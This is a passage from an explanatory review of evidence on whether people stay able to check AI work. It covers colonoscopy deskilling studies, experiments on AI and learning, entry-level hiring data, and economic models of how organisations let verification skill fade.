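|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
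| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. For example, someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

The kind of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose among fixed options, as most checking requires. They may have done better when people created something, such as a text or an image, but there were too few results to be sure.

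Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which fits Agarwal's advice to divide the cases between them. Chanda's results also fit the overall pattern. On the questions that three physicians rated, the language model alone was right about 87% of the time, somewhat more often than the physicians who used it.

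These averages weight all errors equally. A team that is slightly less accurate than the AI alone could still be safer if the person catches the few errors that would kill someone, but most of these experiments were not designed to test this.

Still, the evidence suggests that a checker needs to be good at the task, because people who are worse at it than the AI tend to make its answers worse. It also shows that being good at the task isn't enough. Skitka's students could all read a gauge, and Chanda's physicians gave up answers they had already got right. None of these failures required a loss of skill. If checkers also lose skill through lack of practice, they will be less able to tell when to overrule the machine, even if they pay as much attention as before.

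## Do people who already have a skill lose it when AI does part of the work?

Colonoscopy is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured experts' unaided performance before and after AI arrived. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube through the patient's large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. AI programs can now mark possible growths on the video.

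### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using an AI program in late 2021. The endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The program came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared about three months before the program was introduced with about three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction.

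| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points. That interval is calculated as if the 1,443 unaided colonoscopies were independent, but only 19 doctors did them. If some doctors' detection rates changed much more than others', the true uncertainty is larger.

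The bottom row of the table shows that the doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months before, though that difference could be due to chance. This is odd, because the same program had raised detection by about 20% in an earlier trial. Perhaps the doctors had lost so much skill that even the AI couldn't make up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would explain the result without any loss of skill. In that case, 22.4% was the normal unaided rate for these patients, and a 20% improvement would bring it to about 27%, not far from the actual 25.3%.

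The patients may have changed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The median age of the unaided patients fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas more than twice as often in patients over 60 as in younger ones. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, so the known changes partly cancel out.

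Adjusting for sex and for whether a patient was over 60 barely changed the result. But Budzyń and colleagues could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, concludes that some difference between the two groups probably remained. She also notes that detection was below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

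The doctors may also have been more rushed after AI arrived. However, many of the extra patients presumably took appointments that would otherwise have gone to screening patients, so the total workload may not have risen much. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to settle this. It also had no comparison centres that carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter would look like an effect of AI.

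Detection fell at all four centres, by 12 points where it started highest and by less than one point where it started lowest. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the total fall, while the 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because doctors who happened to find a lot of adenomas in the autumn would tend to find fewer in the winter anyway. That can explain why some rates fell further than others, but it explains the overall fall only if the whole group had an unusually good autumn.

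The doctors found roughly six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. If they did start to miss growths, they probably missed mostly less dangerous ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the Polish result a "signal", its label for findings from a single study or from a design open to confounding.

### Norway and Japan

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) 5 millimetres or larger.

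| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors ended up 1.1 points below where they had started. A rough 95% interval, which again ignores differences between doctors, runs from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. So this is decent evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain after removal vanished once Pedersen and colleagues took account of which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors in that group with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of its 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which pushed the group's average up. (Trainees are a separate case because they have little skill to lose, and Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of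 computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that learning with AI improved the quality of their later work.)

The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. AI also didn't improve the experienced Norwegians' detection, so perhaps they took little notice of it and never came to depend on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The effect might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI.

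That doesn't fit the evidence from Japan very well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors also alternated between working with and without it. They analysed 4,712 patients over three years, half examined with AI. For each group of doctors, they kept a running score of successes and failures at finding adenomas, which would have shown a sustained decline.

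Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced maintained a higher rate when working without it, and the others showed no significant change. In Poland, by contrast, detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors in the Japanese study may have improved over its three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some loss of skill. The Polish study was too short for much natural improvement, but its short length also made it vulnerable to a sudden change in patients. Much of the Polish fall probably came from the patients or from chance, given the results of all three studies and the low Polish detection rate even with AI on. A real but smaller effect on the doctors remains possible.

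More studies are appearing, but Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* that publication bias makes it too early to draw an overall conclusion about AI and learning. Journals and newspapers are presumably more likely to report that doctors lost skill than that their skill stayed the same.

### Forgetting and not trying

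Even if the Polish doctors got worse, they probably hadn't forgotten how to find adenomas. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 articles on skills people had stopped using. After more than a year without practice, performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower, so the average person did worse than about 92% of people had done before the break. Performance fell more on tasks that were mental or required accuracy than on tasks that were physical or required speed.

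That is bad news for people whose job is to check an AI's reasoning, but it describes people who had stopped practising altogether. The Polish endoscopists had decades of experience and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they are unlikely to have lost much ability in three months.

The doctors may have paid less attention rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, and UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* also interprets the result as a lapse in vigilance. In an eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes travelled less far across colonoscopy videos that AI was marking. If doctors form this habit, it could persist when the AI is off. Patients would be just as badly off as if the doctors had lost skill,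 but a reminder might be enough to restore the doctors' attention.

A set of randomised experiments shows how quickly people's unaided performance can drop. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online to solve fraction problems or answer reading questions. Some of them had an AI assistant that would give the answer if asked. Partway through, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone had to answer the last three questions alone. They could skip any question without penalty.

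| Last three questions | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but people with AI could meet this requirement by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, so those who remained in the group without AI were better at math. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could have been due to chance.

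These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to multiply fractions. Part of the gap came from participants giving up. In the reading experiment, skipped questions account for up to 7 of the 13 points. Some of the rest may reflect a lack of practice in the AI group, since the other group had just worked through similar questions unaided.

How people used the assistant seems to matter too. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but they chose how to use the AI, so the people who asked for hints may simply have been more diligent.

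Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so the effect may have worn off by the next day. The participants also had little reason to try hard, because their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Endoscopists have more reason to try, because their patients' health and their own professional reputations are at stake. But the experiments show that a drop in unaided performance soon after people use AI is not enough to show that they have lost a skill.

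### Loss that nobody notices

A lasting loss seems more likely when the machine has done all of a task for years. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) describe an accounting firm whose software had long handled its clients' fixed assets, including calculations such as depreciation. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they no longer understood work they had been responsible for all along. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the problem, because the software had kept producing the accounts. The researchers argue that the loss reinforces itself, because people who rely on the software pay less attention to how the work is done, understand the work less and so have to rely on the software more.

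This is closer to deskilling in the strict sense than anything in the colonoscopy studies. But the evidence comes largely from what people at one firm remembered. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived, so the size of the loss is unknown. Some of them may never have learned to do the work by hand, which would be never-skilling.

Surveys can't show how common such losses are. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that in a 2026 survey of US health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Those figures measure how many people fear losing skills, not how many have lost them. People can also overestimate their skills. The accountants didn't notice their loss until the software was gone, and the pilots in Gillen's study rated their flying higher than their simulator performance justified.

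### Does it matter if the skill is no longer needed?

Perhaps some of these skills aren't worth keeping. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, makes this argument in an article by Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*. He used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went wrong. But 15 or 20 years later, he says, the technology has improved so much that surgeons can deal with many of those complications without doing so.

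On this view, the important outcome is how patients do when the AI is on. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Suppose AI raises detection by 8 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off. Doctors would still find adenomas in more patients overall, unless the AI was off for more than 57% of colonoscopies.

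But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may overstate AI's benefit. If the doctors in the comparison groups had already become less careful through using AI, their rates would be unusually low. In the worst case, where this lowered the comparison rate by the full 6 points, AI's real benefit would be only 2 points. AI would then do net harm if it was off for more than a quarter of colonoscopies. Zhou replies that judging this requires checking, for each trial, whether those doctors had used AI before.

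The purpose of finding adenomas is to prevent cancer. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports that, in a large set of US health records, the rate of interval cancers with AI-assisted colonoscopy was nearly half the earlier rate. If AI caused even part of that difference, the benefit would easily outweigh the loss in the Polish study. But the analysis compared patients from 2015–2019 with patients from 2022–2025, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*. Equipment, training and patient selection may all have changed between those periods, and recent patients may have had less time for a cancer to appear.

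The Japanese data also provide slight evidence that AI could make doctors overlook the most dangerous growths. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors working without AI found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate of those working with it. They suggest that AI draws doctors' attention to tiny, harmless growths and away from dangerous ones. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by Okumura and colleagues, reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it.

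The percentages in this exchange seem to be shares of all growths found, not of patients. Since AI helps doctors find more small growths, the dangerous ones would make up a smaller share even if doctors found just as many of them. Per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas is small. The difference in cancers remains, but the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, and Okumura and colleagues think doctors would be unlikely to need AI to spot growths that large. They suspect the two groups of patients differed in some way the study didn't measure. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents cancer.

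Even if results with AI are excellent, Chehade's argument depends on there being another fallback. He says it was acceptable for surgeons to lose some of their skill at open surgery because newer techniques could deal with "many" of the same emergencies. Patients with the remaining complications still need somebody who can do open surgery, and his worry was justified in the years before those techniques arrived. Endoscopists whose AI stops working have no second AI unless the hospital has bought one. Eric Poon of Duke Health says in the same article that when the AI isn't there, "everybody is uncomfortable".

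The argument also fails when the AI does only part of the task. A polyp-detection program can mark only what the camera shows. The doctor still has to steer the camera and inspect the bowel thoroughly. Henry and East think detection rates have predicted cancer so well because they reflect how thorough doctors are. If doctors became less thorough because they trusted the AI, it could not find the growths that never appeared on the screen.

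Finally, people may need the skill in order to check the machine's work. An endoscopist who can no longer recognise a subtle adenoma can't tell when the AI has missed one, and an accountant who has forgotten how depreciation works can't tell whether the software has calculated it correctly. By contrast, a surgeon doesn't have to be good at open surgery to see whether a keyhole operation is going well.

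## How will people become experts if AI does the beginners' work?

The evidence that experienced people lose skill when they work with AI is mixed. But even those who keep all their skill will retire and have to be replaced. Nearly all of today's overseers learned their jobs before AI could do much of the work. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that AI's current productivity gains depend largely on such people and may not last after they retire.

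In the long run, never-skilling may therefore matter more than deskilling, and it is easy to miss. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members with 40-year careers, so 25 retire each year. If their replacements are only half as good at catching errors, the profession's average falls by a little over 1% a year, which employers would hardly notice. After 20 years, the average has fallen by a quarter, and half of the people who could have trained beginners properly have retired.

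This could happen because beginners learn less when AI does their tasks, or because employers stop hiring beginners.

### Programmers learning a new tool

In Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, software developers learned to use Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. According to a summary by Anthropic, the 52 participants were mostly junior. They had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year but didn't know Trio. They had 35 minutes to write two features with it, and some had an AI assistant that would produce the correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz they knew was coming, without using AI.

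Developers with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. Those with it finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which asked what was wrong with a piece of code and why. This is worrying for oversight because people need debugging skills to check code that AI has written. The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned.

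Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
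| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, as high as the developers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. So the overall loss of 17 points seems to be an average across people who lost nothing and people who learned very little.

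These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The four who relied on it to fix errors were the slowest and did worst, which suggests some of them were struggling anyway. The quiz also came straight after the task, and an hour with an unfamiliar library can't show what happens to someone who works this way for five years.

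### School mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a longer and much larger experiment, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions over one term, teachers reviewed a topic, students practised on set problems, and then everyone took an exam without help. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

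The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a guarded version, which had the teachers' solutions and a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. The table uses the estimates from an earlier version of the paper:

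| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Its users didn't think they had learned less. Students with the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

Bastani and colleagues think the main problem was that students relied on the ordinary chatbot for answers. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot solved only about half of the practice problems correctly, but its mistakes in reasoning on a practice problem had no clear effect on how students did on the matching exam question.

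Newer models rarely get school mathematics wrong, which may make the problem harder to see. The estimates imply that an ordinary chatbot that made no mistakes would have raised practice scores by about 36 percentage points, as much as the guarded tutor did. A teacher who looked only at practice work couldn't have told which one the students had used. A manager who sees only a junior employee's finished reports has the same difficulty.

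### Can AI train people faster?

The guarded tutor prevented the harm but didn't improve exam results, even though students did more than twice as well on practice problems. Other experiments are more encouraging. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people doing mathematics problems. Those given help written by ChatGPT had a learning gain of 17%, compared with about 2% for those given no help. ChatGPT's hints also did slightly better than hints written by human tutors, though that difference could be due to chance. This was an easier test for the AI than the one in Turkey, where the comparison group had textbooks and notes.

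*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of disadvantaged students, found that AI mentoring could help them manage their own learning when its rules barred it from giving answers. Better models alone don't seem to be enough. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that combined the results of many studies, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT.

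Brookings describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,000 customer service agents. An AI assistant made novice and low-skilled agents 34% more productive but hardly affected the most experienced. The assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations, so it could pass on what they knew. The researchers also found that when the software was down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something from it.

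Brookings replies that customer service mostly involves finding an answer somebody already knows. It contrasts this with an experiment on management consultants, who did about 19 percentage points worse with AI on a task the AI could not solve. An assistant that teaches people the usual answers may not teach them to recognise unusual cases, where an overseer matters most.

The more general argument for AI tutors is that individual tuition works very well. The psychologist Benjamin Bloom found that it raised results by about two standard deviations, so the average tutored student did better than about 98% of an ordinary class. AI could make tutoring cheap enough for everyone. Brookings accepts this in principle but says that students want answers, and that a company whose chatbot didn't give them would lose users to a competitor. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*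 (2025) also warns that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance, although Microsoft sells such tools.

Claude and ChatGPT both have learning modes meant to build understanding, so Brookings probably exaggerates when it says that no commercial product makes users work things out for themselves. It is less clear whether a junior employee with a deadline will switch one on. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the seven people who asked the AI only about concepts finished about three minutes sooner than the average developer without AI and scored almost as well. That is weak evidence that AI can speed up learning, but it also shows that some people will use it that way without being told to.

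A guarded tutor for real work would be harder to build than one for school. Bastani's tutor had the teachers' solutions, so it could give hints that led to the right answer. Supervisors often give junior lawyers problems because nobody has solved them yet, so a tutor would have no solution to base its hints on.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Tutoring also can't replace years of practice on the job, and young people may be finding it harder to get those jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked employment of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at US firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work language models could affect.

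Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The number of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the number aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

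The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks. Where they used it to assist their own work, employment was generally flat or rising, and workers over 40 did slightly better. AI seems to be substituting for beginners while complementing their seniors, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their figures don't prove AI is the cause.

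*Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, attributes the fall in young people's employment to interest rates. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, and job adverts in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the fall in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganised their work around AI. Adverts for junior and senior jobs also fell roughly in parallel.

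They explain how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If nobody is hired or dismissed for a year, the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size, because as many people age into it as age out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the change in young workers' employment between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

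| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates makes no difference, although the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, which is the best reply to Iscenko and Curto Millet. Their point about timing is still a good reason to doubt that AI caused the early part of the fall.

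Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap. With all three adjustments, what remains of the gap could be due to chance. If graduates' jobs suffered for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

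Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. They have fallen roughly 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations since mid-2020, but about 13 of those points only reversed that boom.

Other data are less alarming. In a national survey, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Research on Swedish job adverts, described in ProMarket, found little evidence of an effect from ChatGPT. In the United States, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

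These findings don't necessarily conflict. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop is employed, even though she isn't learning to program. Brookings also cites a study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of 65 million workers at 280,000 firms, in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior hiring compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some professions, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

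A profession that hires few beginners for five years will be short of experienced people later, whether AI or high interest rates caused the drop in hiring. But hiring usually recovers after interest rates fall, and it may not if AI keeps improving.

### Who pays for training?

An employer who foresees a shortage of experts may still not train more of them. The economist Gary Becker explained that employers hesitate to pay for general skills, which are useful at other firms too, because a rival can hire the trained worker without having paid for the training.

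Most beginners have too little money to pay for their own training, so they work in exchange for it. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. With these fees, the firm recovers the cost of training her before she can leave.

AI can now do much of that simple work. *Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, models how this affects the bargain. AI raises the floor, or what someone can produce with almost no training, which makes a beginner's labour less useful in exchange for training. But it may also raise the ceiling, or what a fully trained person can produce. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) reports Garicano and Rayo's rule that training is sure to remain worthwhile if the ceiling is more than *e*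 (about 2.718) times the floor.

A simplified version of the argument shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid and can leave at any time to earn whatever her current skill is worth. The firm has to teach her just fast enough to make staying worthwhile. If she discounts future income at 10% a year, her output has to grow by 10% a year. The firm discounts at the same rate, so in today's money each year of her work is worth her starting output. The firm's gain is therefore that amount multiplied by the number of years she takes to reach the ceiling.

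With a ceiling of $100,000 a year, the results are:

| Floor (starting output) | Years of training | Firm's gain, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 16 | $322,000 |
| $40,000 | 9 | $367,000 |
| $60,000 | 5 | $306,000 |
| $80,000 | 2 | $179,000 |
| $90,000 | 1 | $95,000 |

A higher floor makes each year of training more valuable to the firm but leaves fewer years. The firm's gain peaks when the floor is about $37,000, which is $100,000 divided by *e*. Below that, AI does no harm, because the firm could get the same result by quickly teaching a beginner up to $37,000. Above it, the gain shrinks as AI improves. If hiring and supervising a trainee costs $200,000, the firm stops taking on trainees when the floor nears $80,000, even though a fully trained person still produces more than AI alone.

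If AI also doubles the ceiling to $200,000, a floor of $80,000 gives nine years of training and a gain of $733,000. So the outcome depends on whether AI improves beginners' output faster than experts', and a firm can't tell that just from how many junior tasks AI has taken over.

Garicano and Rayo therefore suggest that trainees agree to lower pay for some years after they qualify, or that the government offer grants or loans. They also suggest that universities bring students above the floor before they start work. Rayo prefers this last option and recommends teaching general principles, which he thinks help people direct AI and judge its output. But the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study seem to have learned debugging by getting stuck, so universities would probably have to provide a lot of practice as well.

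### High-learning and low-learning economies

In Garicano and Rayo's model, a firm and a trainee can make a private bargain whenever training benefits both. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, argue that workers can learn too little even when nothing prevents such bargains. In their model, people learn only by doing tasks, and the skill is useful throughout the industry. A firm that automates a task ignores the learning its workers lose, because other firms would have received most of the benefit. A single worker can't change this by accepting lower pay, since one worker's pay is too small to affect what the firm automates.

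In the model, technology can do beginners' tasks, and it can also help managers create new tasks for beginners to learn from. Managers are former workers, so the supply of good managers depends on how much beginners learned earlier.

Where people can learn a lot from their work, the same economy can settle in either of two stable states. In the high-learning state, firms automate little, and beginners learn a lot and become skilled managers, who create more work for the next beginners. In the low-learning state, firms automate most beginners' tasks, few people become skilled, and managers create less new work. Where people can learn only a little from their work, the economy has only one stable state.

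Cheaper AI leads people to learn even more in the high-learning state, because there it mainly helps managers create tasks. In the low-learning state, it mainly replaces beginners and pushes learning towards zero. Afrouzi and colleagues call the end of that process a human-capital trap.

Neither firms nor young workers would necessarily notice that they were in the worse, low-learning state. Profits are about the same in both states, and beginners' wages are higher in the low-learning one. But workers are worse off over their whole careers, because they never acquire the skill that would have made them productive managers.

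A general tax on AI could backfire because it would discourage creating new tasks as well as automating old ones. Afrouzi and colleagues instead propose taxing profits from automation and subsidizing spending on new tasks at the same rate. The rate would be highest when the economy was closest to the trap.

This is a theory, and nobody has measured which state any real economy is in. It also leaves out AI tutors. If beginners could learn well from them instead of from their tasks, automating those tasks would do less damage. The tax would be hard to administer, because a law firm may use the same AI subscription to review contracts and to design a new service, and would have an incentive to report that it was mostly designing the service. Even a successful subsidy would produce better overseers only if the new tasks taught people to recognise the AI's mistakes.

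## Why might an organisation knowingly let its checking skill run down?

The accountants who no longer understood their own firm's depreciation figures had lost the skill without noticing. A firm that knew this was happening might still have allowed it, because keeping people in practice costs money every week and much of the benefit comes on the rare days when the software is wrong or unavailable. Several recent economic models assume that an organisation knows exactly how fast its people's skill is fading, and in most of them it still lets some of that skill fade.

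### A better checker makes skill worth less

In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, imagine staff who look for a particular kind of error with the help of an automated checker. Some evidence of an error is available to anybody, such as a program that crashes. Human skill adds more evidence, and so does the checker. The total determines what share of errors the staff catch at a given rate of false alarms. (The false-alarm rate has to be fixed, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error.)

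If staff wrongly reject 5% of good work, the share of errors they catch is Φ(√(baseline + skill + checker) − 1.645). Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50%. With Gan and Gan's baseline of 0.25, the formula shows what one more unit of skill is worth:

| Automated checker | Errors caught with 2 units of skill | With 3 units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of action (0) | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12 points |
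| Weak (2.25) | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| Strong (16) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

Skill is worth most when the checker is down, but that may not happen often. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a working checker has a 3% chance of being down in the next period. Allowing for that chance, the third unit of skill would catch an average of about 7.6 more errors per hundred in the next period with the weak checker, and about 0.5 more with the strong one. An organisation that was paying for only as much training as was worth the cost will therefore cut back when it gets a better checker.

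Gan and Gan then calculate how much practice and training an organisation would choose. It plans indefinitely ahead, knows that skill fades by 15% a period and bears the full cost of every error it misses. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
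|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation with made-up parameters, so they can't predict how much skill a real organisation will lose. But they show how far a sensible plan can run skill down. When the strong checker fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with the roughly 13% that people with no special training would have caught.

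The organisation hasn't made a mistake by its own standards. Over the long run, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker, compared with 15.0% with the weak one. During interruptions, it misses more with the strong checker (41.3%, compared with 23.0%), but the checker works 80% of the time, and the errors avoided then outnumber the extra errors missed during interruptions.

That reasoning assumes that every missed error is equally costly and that errors are no more common when the checker is down. Both assumptions may be false. For example, a software update could disable the checker and introduce bugs at the same time, and an organisation that hadn't allowed for this would keep too little skill. Keeping only some of its skill could also make the organisation much safer. Being able to catch at least half of the errors at any moment would raise its costs by about 15% with the strong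 checker, and wouldn't raise them with the other two.

### When skill and the checker are complements

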